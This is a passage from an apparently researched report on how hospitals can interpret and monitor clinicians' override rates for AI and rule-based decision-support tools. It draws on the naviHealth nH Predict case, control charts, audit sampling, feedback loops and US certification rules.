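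Similar wording in the model's suggestions and the patient's record is also weak evidence that the clinician agreed with the model. In the later Penda trial, clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record. Copied text shows that they used a suggestion, but not that they checked it.

The experiments with planted errors in diagnostic advice suggest that clinicians would miss some mistakes in drafts too. The risk could be greater with drafts, because a clinician can sign one without first working out what it should say. But a clinician who has just seen the patient may quickly notice if the draft includes a symptom the patient never mentioned.

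### Clear rejections and timely answers

The tools differ in both how clearly they record a rejection and how quickly a hospital can find out whether it was justified.

| Tool | What counts as a rejection | How clear the record is | When the truth is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert with a response | Dismissal | Clear if clinicians answer, but the reason may not be | Usually within days, though definitions of sepsis differ |
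| Image reader with buttons | Rejection or request for rework | Clear when someone clicks, but many results get no click | Soon, if a specialist redoes the measurement |
| Image reader compared with a report | Different findings | Depends on extracting and matching the findings | After expert review, a biopsy or later scans |
| Language-model warnings | Warning still present at the end | Doesn't separate rejected warnings from unseen ones | Within days for some tests, but otherwise after expert review or follow-up |
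| AI-drafted notes and replies | Edit | Poor, because of style changes and unread drafts | The same day for a note, if someone checks it against a recording of the visit |

When a Mayo Clinic specialist corrects an AI's outline, the correction records the disagreement and provides a better answer to compare with the AI's, often before anyone uses the result for a patient. This works because checking outlines is part of the specialists' job. A doctor who gets a sepsis alert or a drafted reply in the middle of a busy clinic has much less time to check it, and the hospital may have to pay someone else to find out whether the advice was right.

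## What happens when the rate becomes a target or training data?

Some organisations judge staff by how closely they follow the software, hide recommendations that people usually override, or use the overrides to retrain a model. Each of these changes how people respond to the software or which responses reach the log, so the override rate no longer measures the same thing.

### A forecast with a 1% target

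The clearest example of the first use comes from naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. The company manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Its tool, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will spend in a nursing home by comparing the patient with similar people in a database of six million. The tool's users are licensed clinicians, such as nurses and physical therapists, and asking for more days than the forecast is their equivalent of an override. They work for the payer, though, so this is not ordinary decision support.

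*Finalist*, the Pulitzer Prize site's collection of Ross and Herman's (2023) articles for the health news outlet STAT, describes internal documents that set targets for these case managers. In 2022 they had to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast days, and in 2023 within 1%. naviHealth applied the limit to the total, so under the 1% target, if the tool forecast a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could add up to no more than 101 days. Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing paperwork late.

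One case manager had 27 patients. If the tool forecast 17 days for each of them, or 459 days in total, a 1% margin would allow only about four and a half extra days across all 27. Ross and Herman describe a stroke patient with a forecast of 20 days, when the average for severely impaired stroke patients was almost double that. Letting that one patient stay for 38 days would add 18 days, about four times the margin for all the case manager's patients.

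The 2023 target also counted short stays, which happen when patients quickly return to hospital or choose to recover at home. These would offset some longer stays and make the target easier to meet. Oddly, if a patient with a 17-day forecast got worse and went back to hospital after five days, the case manager would gain 12 days to use for other patients.

### The company's account and the lawsuit

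A naviHealth spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the 1% target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to an individual patient's care. If a case manager missed the target, supervisors would look into the reasons.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, can approve care but can't deny it. The company says that only physician medical directors can deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It says coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help set the dates when they review whether a patient still needs nursing-home care.

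Even on this account, the forecast could affect denials. At each review, the coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who can end coverage. An early forecast can therefore move up the first date when a denial is likely. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, so the directors must depend heavily on coordinators to choose cases and assemble records.

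Ross and Herman also found a case from 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth. The tool had estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that figure in concluding that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, and her insurer stopped paying on day 17. The citation doesn't prove that the forecast decided the outcome, but it is some evidence that the tool and the denials were not completely separate.

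Patients and patients' estates sued in November 2023. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used the 1% target to limit employees' discretion to depart from the forecast. The judge later dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. The surviving claims, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

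In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). But it required the company to produce records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors. Those records could show how much the target mattered. The court did not require the company to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, so the case may show who made the decisions but not how often the forecasts were wrong.

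The order also cites a US Senate report, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the insurer began using the contractor naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019. It introduced both at the same time, so it is unclear from the increase which of them was responsible.

The case is still far from trial. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to treat the suit as a class action, and set a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027. In August, the Estate of Gene B. Lokken filed *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), which opposes the company's late attempt to add the filed-rate defence. That defence generally protects prices that a company has filed with a regulator. Because the plaintiffs want damages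 partly for overpaid premiums, adding it could affect how much money is at stake.

According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the plaintiffs also claim that patients who appeal denials based on nH Predict win more than 90% of the time. That figure covers only appealed denials, and few patients appeal. Suppose patients appealed 20 of 1,000 denials and won 18. If nobody checked the other 980, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 18 to 998. Patients with strong cases are also probably more likely to appeal. Still, appeals are in one way a better sign of trouble than case managers' requests, because patients don't have a performance target.

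### Why a managed rate stops measuring disagreement

A case manager who expects trouble for every extra day will probably ask for fewer, including days that patients need. In the override equation, the target lowers both the override-when-wrong rate, d, and the override-when-right rate, f, but not the error rate, e. The following figures are illustrative, and a wrong forecast means one that is too short for the patient.

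| | Before the target | With the target | With the target, errors double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that are too short (e) | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Staff ask for more days when the forecast is too short (d) | 60% | 15% | 15% |
| Staff ask for more days when it is long enough (f) | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Override rate (O) | 20% | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| Wrong forecasts that staff accept, per 1,000 | 80 | 170 | 340 |

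The override rate falls by three-quarters although the forecasts are no better. It also becomes much less sensitive to errors. Doubling the errors would have raised the rate by 10 points before the target, but raises it by only 2.6 points with the target. A manager who compared the first and last columns would see the rate drop from 20% to 7.2% and might conclude that the tool had improved.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people are under pressure to improve it. Coaching can create that pressure, as threats can. When Penda's coaching halved its "left in red" rate, some clinicians may have given better care, while others could have reworded their notes until the warning cleared. Penda could investigate these possibilities because it had independent ratings of the visits. According to Ross and Herman, naviHealth has published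 no studies of how accurate nH Predict is in practice, so outsiders can't tell whether staff who kept to the forecast were following good advice.

Managers can also make the rate misleadingly high. If a hospital praised doctors for their independence and treated accepting the AI's advice as laziness, f would rise, and overrides would again be weaker evidence of errors.

### Hiding the alerts that people override

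A hospital can also lower its override rate by removing alerts that clinicians are likely to reject. Singh and colleagues note that researchers have built models to predict overrides so that hospitals can suppress those alerts. This is meant to reduce alert fatigue, and the reasoning is sensible, because showing doctors an alert they will dismiss anyway wastes their time and may distract them from a more useful one.

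Suppose a hospital shows 1,000 alerts a week and clinicians override 900 of them. A filter hides the 500 alerts with the highest predicted chance of an override, and clinicians would have overridden 495 of those. The hospital has halved the interruptions and lost only five of the 100 alerts that clinicians would have accepted. The override rate for the remaining alerts falls from 90% to 81% (405 out of 500), although none of those alerts has changed.

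If 200 of the 900 overrides rejected correct advice, and the hidden alerts had the same mix, then besides those five the filter would hide about 110 correct warnings that clinicians would have dismissed. Hiding these may make little difference to patients in the short run. But the hospital might have gotten clinicians to act on some of them by rewording the alerts or sending them to someone else, and it has less reason to try once the alerts are hidden.

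An alert can affect care even when clinicians override it. Doctors overrode most of the kidney-disease alerts that Samal and colleagues studied, yet the alerts helped lower patients' blood pressure. A filter trained on those overrides could hide an alert that was working.

The filter's accuracy can be misleading too. For the drug-allergy alerts at the Alabama hospital, a program that always predicted an override would be right 98.9% of the time. A hospital that used it to filter alerts would hide every allergy alert, including those for potentially life-threatening reactions.

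The hospital needs to predict whether an alert is wrong for the patient, and predicting overrides is a poor substitute. In the 2016–2017 intensive-care study, clinicians overrode kidney and dose alerts equally often, but reviewers considered far fewer of the dose overrides appropriate. A filter based on each category's override rate would treat the two alike and hide many dose warnings that clinicians should have followed. Training a filter on reviewers' judgements would avoid this, but the hospital would have to pay for the reviews.

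A filter that hides alerts also removes the evidence that could correct it. If new patients or a new drug make a hidden alert useful again, clinicians can't accept it because they never see it. Singh and colleagues call this the no-self-correction problem. They warn that the system can fail a small group of patients who needed the missing advice, even when the override rate is low and the model is internally consistent.

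### Overrides as training data

Singh and colleagues propose using overrides to improve the advice. Developers already train language models on human preferences by asking people which of two answers is better. An override gives similar information, because the clinician has rejected one action and usually chosen another. A modified recommendation gives more, because it shows which way the advice should change. If a doctor halves a suggested dose, for example, the drug was probably right and the dose too high.

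The authors work for a company called Altitude and say the idea came from their work on a live system in clinics whose pay depends on patients' outcomes. Their April 2026 paper describes a method but does not test it. They say validation is under way and they will report it separately.

The method depends on separating five types of override:

| Type | Why the clinician overrides | Example | What the developer should change |
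|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something the software doesn't | The patient admits to not taking a medicine | The patient information the model uses |
| Judgement | Has the same information and disagrees | The patient's potassium is too high for the drug | The model's ranking of treatments |
| Workflow | Agrees but can't act now | No time to counsel the patient during this visit | Nothing (leave it out of training) |
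| Protocol | Must follow a local rule | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The model's description of the clinic |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to act | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug | The estimate of the clinician's skill, and perhaps the support on offer |

This list is useful even to a hospital that never retrains a model, because each type of override calls for a different response. But clinicians don't label their overrides this way. A second model would have to infer the type from the clinician's history, the action they chose instead, what their colleagues do and any reason they gave. The recorded reasons are often poor, as the Saudi and Alabama hospitals found. One override can also have several causes, so Singh and colleagues would give each type a probability.

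### Thirty-five of fifty doctors

The capability type matters most in the paper's main example. The software recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that, according to Singh and colleagues, lowers the risk of hospital admission in heart failure by about 26%. Of 50 primary care doctors, 15 accept the recommendation and 35 override it, referring the patient to a cardiologist because they are unsure how to start the drug. A model that simply counted these decisions would rank referral above the drug and eventually stop recommending a treatment that was right for the patients. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

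Their remedy is to give more weight to clinicians who are skilled in the area concerned. Let R(a) be the value of an action a for the patient, and let κ (kappa) be the clinician's skill, from 0 to 1. (This κ has nothing to do with the kappa that measures agreement between reviewers.) The chance that a clinician prefers referral to the drug is then

P = σ(β × [R(referral) − R(drug)]), with β = β₀ + β₁κ

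where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two actions are equally good, P is 50%. The larger β is, the more reliably the clinician picks the better one.

The naive model uses the same skill value, β, for every doctor. With β set to 1, a 70% override rate means that referral is better by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 on the model's scale. The corrected model uses each doctor's own β and also weights each response by β in training, so the option with the larger sum of β² comes out ahead. If the 35 doctors who override have a skill of 0.2, as in the paper, and the 15 who accept have a skill of 0.9, the sums are 1.4 for referral and 12.15 for the drug, so the model favors the drug even though most doctors chose referral.

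| Constants | Total weight of 35 overrides | Total weight of 15 acceptances | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₀ = 0.5, β₁ = 1 | 17.2 | 29.4 | The drug |
| β₀ = 1, β₁ = 0.5 | 42.4 | 31.5 | Referral |

So allowing for skill does not guarantee the right answer. In this example, β₁ has to be at least about 0.9 times β₀ for the drug to come out ahead, and Singh and colleagues don't give values for either constant.

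A bigger difficulty is identifying which clinicians are skilled. The method estimates skill by checking how well the current model predicts each clinician's choices, then updates the model using those estimates, and repeats. If the model starts by ranking referral first, the 35 doctors who refer will agree with it and appear skilled, while the 15 who prescribe the drug will appear unskilled. The next round will then give the 35 even more weight.

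Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity. They would base the first skill estimates on credentials, specialty and experience, then check the trained model against patients' outcomes. If the actions it preferred were associated with worse outcomes, they would discard it and start again with stronger assumptions about who is skilled. This is a reasonable safeguard, but sicker patients may be more likely to be referred, which would make referral look harmful even if it helped. Singh and colleagues accept that the check needs careful causal analysis.

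They also give an example in which experienced internists override the drug recommendation 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career ones 80%. They infer from the internists' 15% that the recommendation is right in about 85% of cases. By the override equation, this is true if internists override every wrong recommendation and no right ones. If they instead override 60% of wrong ones and 10% of right ones, the recommendation is right in 90% of cases. The internists are probably a better guide than the whole group, but their override rate still isn't the recommendation's error rate.

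Skilled clinicians can also share a mistaken habit. If local specialists all avoid a useful treatment, giving their decisions more weight would make the model deteriorate faster. Singh and colleagues also warn that the method could learn unjustified differences in how clinicians treat patients from minority groups, and say it needs a fairness constraint before anyone deploys it widely.

A clinic's choices can also depend on how it is paid. Under fee-for-service payment, a referral brings in more billable visits, while a clinic that earns more for good outcomes may prefer to start the drug itself. The framework therefore includes the payment contract in its estimate of an action's value. This could help separate financial motives from medical ones, but it also means that the "best" action can depend partly on who is paying. Such incentives can also distort training data. If a developer had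 used requests for extra days from naviHealth's case managers as training data while the 1% target was in force, the small number of requests would have made the forecasts look right.

### When a model learns from its own advice

Retraining can also go wrong when people accept the advice, because doing so changes the records the model learns from. Suppose a group of patients needs 20 days in a nursing home on average, but a model forecasts 16. Some patients leave on the forecast day regardless of need, and the rest stay as long as they need to. The developer then retrains the model on the average length of stay.

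| Share of patients who leave on the forecast day | Average stay in the first round | Forecast after five rounds of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 days | 19.9 days |
| 90% | 16.4 days | 17.6 days |
| 99% | 16.04 days | 16.2 days |

Retraining soon corrects the forecast when half the patients stay as long as they need to, but the error hardly shrinks when almost everyone leaves on the forecast day. In the second case, the average stay would also be within an hour of the forecast, so a developer who checked only past stays would find nothing wrong.

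The records can even make a correct forecast worse. Suppose three patients need 12, 16 and 20 days, so that the average of 16 is exactly right, but nobody may stay longer than the forecast. They stay for 12, 16 and 16 days, and the new average is 14.7. After another round of retraining, the forecast is 13.8 days, and it keeps falling towards 12. (naviHealth's target was looser than this, because it applied to a case manager's patients as a group.)

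Nobody outside the company knows whether anything like this has happened with nH Predict. A spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the database includes other Medicare Advantage members, but the company declined to give further details of its sources. Even without a loop, past stays are a questionable guide to what patients need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, pointed out to them that some people leave a nursing home because they can't afford to stay.

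The same loop can affect a model that learns from clinicians' responses. A clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought adds thousands of apparent endorsements to the training data. Singh and colleagues expect this to be worst soon after launch, before there is enough outcome data to show that those acceptances mean little. They suggest letting early responses change the model only slightly and looking for clinicians who accept almost everything.

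Singh and colleagues also describe how all of these problems could combine. An organisation trains its clinicians to refer fewer patients to cardiologists, so they override the software when it recommends a referral. The model learns from the overrides and recommends referral less often. A few patients who need a cardiologist then get worse, and their records show that their heart failure deteriorated but not that the model failed to recommend a referral. To catch this, Singh and colleagues would sometimes show recommendations that the model ranks low, compare its advice with clinical guidelines, and track what it has stopped recommending.

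## How should overrides be monitored, and what do the rules require?

The override rate is most useful when nobody is rewarded for changing it and the hospital regularly checks the advice. In a sensible design, the hospital charts the rate as an early warning and has independent reviewers check a random sample of recommendations to estimate how often the advice is wrong. No study appears to have tested the whole design, although most of its parts are standard in quality control.

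### Defining the event and setting a baseline

Before launching each tool, the hospital should write down what counts as an override, a deferral and a partial acceptance. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues, 2026) also proposes logging which patients were eligible for the tool and whether the software was running at the time. The paper is a conceptual proposal, and two of its authors work for a company that develops diagnostic software.

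Counting eligible patients helps a hospital notice missing alerts. If 400 patients a week qualify for a reminder and it fires for only 280, something is wrong even if nobody has overridden anything. The count has to come from a separate query, because one that reused the outdated drug code from the amiodarone rule would have missed the same patients.

Most tools can run silently for a few weeks, storing recommendations without showing them. This shows how often the tool would fire and how often clinicians already do what it would recommend. It can also reveal a weak model before it affects anyone. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of how clinical AI is evaluated after it is built, cites a 2022 study by Kwong and colleagues in which a model's performance dropped markedly in its first silent trial.

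The baseline override rate has to come from the early months of live use, preferably after the team has stopped adjusting thresholds and prompts. A silent run can't provide it, because nobody is responding to the advice. The hospital should run its first audit in the same months so that it also has a baseline for how often the tool is wrong.

Baselines also go out of date. The Seoul hospital's override rate started rising after a year, and a new software version can change both the advice and how clinicians respond to it. Each major version therefore needs a new baseline and a new audit. If a hospital resets only the baseline, a version that is worse from its first day will look normal.

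### Choosing which groups to chart

The hospital should calculate the override rate separately by software version, site, professional role and patient group, since a pooled rate can hide a serious failure in any of them. Kirchhoff and colleagues give the example of a senior specialist who overrides most alerts and a junior doctor who accepts most of them. The specialist's overrides may mean the alerts are not specific enough, while the junior doctor may need training or may be relying too much on the software.

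But each extra group leaves fewer recommendations per chart. It makes sense to choose in advance a few groups for which the tool is most likely to fail, such as dialysis patients for a drug-dosing tool. Small groups can have quarterly charts instead of monthly ones.

### Two kinds of control chart

A p-chart plots a percentage over time, with a centre line at the baseline and a control limit on each side. If the baseline is p and there are n recommendations a month, the usual limits are

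p ± 3 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

With a baseline of 12.5% and 1,000 recommendations a month, the limits are 9.4% and 15.6%. If nothing has changed and the recommendations are independent, a point will fall outside the limits by chance about once in 370 months.

A p-chart is good at catching sudden, large changes, such as an alert that starts firing for the wrong patients, but it is much slower to catch small ones. In the earlier worked example, the override rate rose from 12.5% to 15% when errors doubled, but fell to 11.2% when clinicians also checked less. Both rates are inside the limits. A month with a true rate of 15% has about a 28% chance of crossing the upper limit, and a month with a true rate of 11.2% has about a 3% chance of crossing the lower one.

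A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up small departures from the baseline instead of judging each month alone. To look for a fall, the hospital keeps a running total, L, which starts at zero and changes each month:

new L = max(0, L + baseline − this month's rate − k)

The allowance k stops ordinary fluctuations from building up, and the chart signals when L passes a limit, h. A second total tracks increases in the same way. Suppose k is 0.5 percentage points and h is 5. If the rate stays at 11.2%, L grows by 0.8 points a month (12.5 − 11.2 − 0.5) and passes 5 in the seventh month.

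| Change in the override rate | Average wait with the p-chart | Average wait with the CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% to 15% | 3–4 months | about 3 months |
| 12.5% to 11.2% | over 30 months | about 7 months |

With these settings, the CUSUM would give a false alarm roughly once every 300 months, so it gains most of its speed without many more false alarms.

These figures are too optimistic if responses are clustered by clinician. The clustering in the earlier sample-size example would widen the p-chart's limits to about 5% and 20%, and neither change would stand out in a single month. A hospital can allow for clustering by setting the limits from the month-to-month variation in its own baseline period, though this works well only with a fairly long baseline.

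The p-chart can also miss large changes in a small group's override rate. With only 50 recommendations a month, its upper limit is 26.5% and its lower limit is below zero, so even a month with no overrides would not trigger an alarm.

### Why a low rate needs an inquiry too

A hospital should investigate an unusually low override rate as seriously as a high one. The tool may have improved, but clinicians may also have stopped checking its advice, a manager may have set a target, or a filter may be hiding the alerts that people used to reject.

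Staff can start with the explanations that are easiest to check. They can see whether the software version, the log or the definition of an override has changed, then whether the number of alerts or the mix of patients has. A change in staffing or hospital policy may explain whatever these checks don't, as it partly did with the Mayo Clinic's isolation alert. Staff can also read the override comments, which often describe a fault, but a lack of complaints doesn't show that the tool is working properly.

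The override rate can also stay the same while the advice gets worse, so audits have to happen on a schedule as well as after an alarm.

### An audit of 400 recommendations

Suppose reviewers check 200 overridden recommendations and 200 accepted ones, each chosen at random. With 1,000 recommendations a month and an override rate of 12.5%, it takes about two months to collect 200 overrides. If the hospital's true error rates match the worked example, the reviewers would find roughly these numbers:

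| | At launch | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 12.5% | 11.2% |
| Wrong among 200 overridden | 48 | 71 |
| Wrong among 200 accepted | 5 | 14 |
| Estimated error rate | 5.2% | 10.2% |
| Approximate 95% interval | 3.2–7.2% | 7.0–13.4% |

The hospital can't simply divide the 53 wrong recommendations at launch by 400, which would give 13%, because overrides make up half of the sample but only an eighth of all recommendations. It has to weight each group by its real share:

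(0.125 × 48/200) + (0.875 × 5/200) = 5.2%

In the audit, the error rate rose by an estimated 5 percentage points (95% interval about 1.2 to 8.8) even though the override rate fell. The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the tool has got worse, but not that the error rate has exactly doubled.

Most of the uncertainty at launch comes from the accepted recommendations, because there are so many of them and the reviewers found only five errors in the sample. An exact confidence interval for their error rate runs from about 0.8% to 5.7%. Reviewing more accepted recommendations and fewer overridden ones (290 and 110) would shrink the margin of error for the overall rate only slightly, from 2.0 to about 1.9 points.

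A simple random sample of 400 would be about as precise and take the same work, but reviewers would find only about 20 wrong recommendations for the hospital to learn from, compared with 53 in the split sample.

The audit also estimates the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians override (d), which falls from 58% at launch to 39% later. A fall like that would be a good reason to look at how clinicians use the tool, but with samples this size it could easily be due to chance.

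Auditing 400 recommendations takes 200 hours of staff time if two people review every case and each review takes 15 minutes. A hospital might do this once or twice a year for a high-risk tool and use smaller samples for other tools.

Neither sample includes patients for whom the tool did not alert, so reviewers should also check some of those. In the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model, about 5.4% of hospitalisations that stayed below the alert threshold involved sepsis. A random sample of 60 of them would have had a 96% chance of including at least one missed case. Finding failures that affect one patient in a thousand would require a much larger sample or a search for particular outcomes.

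### Hiding the clinician's response from reviewers

Reviewers should not know whether the clinician accepted or overrode the recommendation. If they do, they may assume that a colleague who had met the patient was probably right. They would then find too many AI errors among the overrides and too few among the acceptances.

Suppose reviewers in the later audit see which recommendations clinicians accepted, and excuse 7 of the 14 wrong ones because clinicians accepted them. The estimated error rate would fall from 10.2% to 7.1%. The estimate of d would rise from 39% to 56%, almost the same as at launch, so the audit would miss the change in clinicians' behaviour it was meant to detect.

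Hiding the clinician's response from reviewers takes some work, because later notes and orders often reveal it. The hospital can show reviewers the chart as it was when the recommendation appeared and ask them to write down their own answer before they see the tool's. They can then look at later test results that might resolve the question, with the treating clinician's decisions removed. Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest a similar approach, a blinded second reader, as one way to measure automation bias.

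Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly reject 3% of correct recommendations, a true error rate of 5% will look like almost 8%. Using two independent reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements, would reduce this problem, and the hospital should report how often the first two agreed. In the Nairobi study, agreement between physicians was only fair, so clear criteria matter as much as the number of reviewers.

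### Deciding who can suspend the tool

Monitoring does little good if the people who see a problem can't act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-generated report, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches results across many patients and can have the system recalibrated or redesigned. A clinician who overrides an alert protects one patient but usually can't change what the software shows for the next. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also warns that poor oversight can create an illusion of control if people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

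Kirchhoff and colleagues recommend that hospitals decide in advance what level of deterioration would justify suspending the tool, who has the authority to do so and how staff will work without it. They also recommend revalidating the tool after any major change to its model, screen or input data.

Who should decide whether to suspend a tool depends on how obvious the fault is. If an alert suddenly fires for every adult, as the antidepressant warning did, somebody on call should be able to turn it off without waiting for a committee. A slow rise in the error rate is harder to judge because suspending the tool also removes its good advice. A committee could compare the harm from the errors with the harm from losing that advice, and might return to the previous version, switch the tool off at one site or let it run silently while engineers investigate.

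Whoever decides whether to switch off the tool should not be judged on how much staff use it, because an adoption target would give them a reason to keep it running.

### How overrides compare with other signals

An override rate is cheap and fast, but so are some other signals that find different faults.

| Signal | Speed | Cost | Best at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Days to months | Very low | Changes in how clinicians respond | Missing alerts and errors nobody notices |
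| Override comments | About a day | Staff time every day | Specific faults that clinicians can see | Missing alerts and faults nobody reports |
| Firing rate | Often within days | Very low | Alerts that surge or disappear | Wrong advice at a steady volume |
| Input drift | Often within days | Low to moderate | Changed codes, new equipment, different patients | Faults in the tool's own logic |
| Patient outcomes | Days to months | Moderate to high | Missed cases and inaccurate predictions | Errors that treatment covers up |
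| Audit sample | Weeks | High | Wrong advice, whether accepted or not | Rare errors and mistakes in the chart itself |

If a hospital could run only one automatic chart, the firing rate would probably be a better choice than the override rate. It would have revealed both the missing lead-test alert and the sudden increase in antiplatelet reminders. The slow loss of amiodarone reminders would have been harder to spot, but a CUSUM chart is designed to detect gradual changes.

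Input drift is a change in the data that go into a model, such as an older patient population or a new laboratory test. Monitoring it can give warning before anyone knows the patients' outcomes. El Arab and colleagues cite a study in which Rohren and colleagues linked variations in an imaging tool's false alarms to the scanner's manufacturer, so a hospital would want to know when it starts using a different scanner. However, many changes in the data are harmless, so drift alone doesn't show that the advice is wrong.

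Overall performance figures can also hide problems. El Arab and colleagues describe work by Kore and colleagues that found clinically meaningful drift without an obvious drop in overall performance. They also cite a study by Chi and colleagues in which a model's calibration got worse while it still ranked patients by risk reasonably well. Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% should have the event. Clinicians are poorly placed to notice calibration errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that they can recognise an explicit contradiction at the bedside, but that in the sepsis case it examined, nobody detected the loss of calibration during routine use.

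### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A useful prediction tool changes patient outcomes, which can make it hard to check its predictions against them. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem, where "performativity" means that a prediction alters the outcome it was meant to predict. TREWS, the sepsis tool from Johns Hopkins, estimates the risk of septic shock if the patient gets only standard care. If a correct alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient never goes into shock, the alert can look like a false alarm.

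Suppose a model flags 100 patients and correctly gives each a 40% risk of an event. Doctors treat 90 of them, and the treatment prevents three-quarters of the events those 90 would have had. Only about 13 of the 100 flagged patients then have the event, instead of 40, so the model seems to have overstated the risk threefold even though its estimates were correct.

Monitoring only untreated patients is a simple way to exclude outcomes that treatment may have changed, but it can hide a failure in the high-risk group because most untreated patients have low predicted risk. Suppose the true risk among flagged patients falls from 40% to 20%, so that many more flags are false alarms. If nobody received treatment, the model's misclassification rate across all patients would rise from 7.8% to 9.8%. Among the 910 untreated patients, it rises only from 2.6% to 2.9%. Feng and colleagues similarly show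 that monitoring the overall misclassification rate without adjusting for treatment can greatly delay detection.

They recommend checking performance among patients with similar predictions instead. In the example, the hospital would look only at flagged patients who were not treated, and expect four events among ten patients before the change and two afterwards. Feng and colleagues prove that this approach can work under either of two conditions. The first is that among patients with the same risk score, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. (The analysis can also account for other recorded patient characteristics.) The second is that doctors' choices about whom to treat do introduce bias, but the bias stays the same over time.

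Overrides affect both conditions. Many flagged patients who go untreated will be those whose doctors overrode the alert, perhaps because the patients looked well. Their event rate might be 20% when the average for flagged patients is 40%. A hospital could still detect a change if that gap stayed constant, but it may shift as doctors gain or lose trust in the tool.

A very low override rate can also make it harder to check the model's flags against outcomes. If doctors treat almost everyone the model flags, few untreated patients remain to show whether the flags were right. The example has only ten such patients per 1,000, so the hospital would have to wait a long time to distinguish a 40% risk from a 20% one.

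Feng and colleagues adapted the CUSUM chart to this setting, with control limits that adjust as the data change. They tested it in simulations and used it to detect a loss of calibration in a risk model during the COVID-19 pandemic. El Arab and colleagues cite a related study by Kim and colleagues, in which feedback loops could make a successful model appear to get worse. A hospital that responded by retraining the model could damage a working tool.

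### How much evidence is there on live monitoring?

There is very little evidence on monitoring clinical AI in use. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 28, 2026, screened 628 records after removing duplicates, and included 18 studies. Only a few of these monitored AI in live or nearly live use. The others mostly tested monitoring methods on data, examined how models fail in new settings, or described how hospitals organise oversight. Most of the 18 studies came from high-income countries, and many were about radiology.

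None of the studies in the review by El Arab and colleagues was a prospective trial of whether monitoring improves care. El Arab and colleagues conclude that live studies show monitoring can detect problems but do not show that one monitoring system leads to better outcomes than another. Their search excluded preprints, regulators' databases and suppliers' reports, and covered clinical AI, not ordinary rule-based alerts. Hospitals may therefore be doing more monitoring than the review suggests.

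The live studies still offer some useful examples of monitoring. Thomas and colleagues had consultants give cases a second reading and tracked patients who returned, which could reveal cases the AI had missed. They also compared software versions. Schinkel and colleagues monitored a model's performance in real time without showing its output to clinicians, and also tracked admissions and the rate of positive tests.

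No study described here has validated an override rate at which a hospital should investigate or suspend a tool. Kirchhoff and colleagues give numerical triggers for deciding which outcomes to measure, but these are scores for a tool's complexity and risk, not override rates, and they call the triggers illustrative and uncalibrated. The three-sigma limits on a p-chart are a convention for controlling false alarms, so a rate that crosses one is unusual but does not by itself show that patients are in danger. A fixed rule such as "investigate above 90%" would flag a large share of drug alerts and miss the dangerous fall in the override rate to 11.2%.

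### What US rules require

The US rule that deals most directly with override data is a certification requirement for health-record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) adopted it in its 2024 HTI-1 rule. Certification is voluntary for developers, but National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that providers need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

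US federal regulations (eCFR) require the software to let users give feedback on "evidence-based" interventions and to let selected staff export that feedback, including the action the user took. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) notes that the possible actions will probably depend on what the intervention is for. According to *DSI Benefits for Clinicians*, clinicians can work with the developer to decide the range of actions, so one hospital's export might separate deferrals from overrides while another's does not.

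The requirement has large gaps for monitoring AI. It doesn't cover "predictive" interventions, which *Decision support interventions* defines as technology that learns relationships from training data and produces an output such as a prediction or recommendation. That category would normally include a trained sepsis model and many language-model tools. The regulation also lists drug-interaction and drug-allergy checks separately from the interventions covered by the feedback clause, so on a plain reading the clause excludes the alerts that researchers have studied most.

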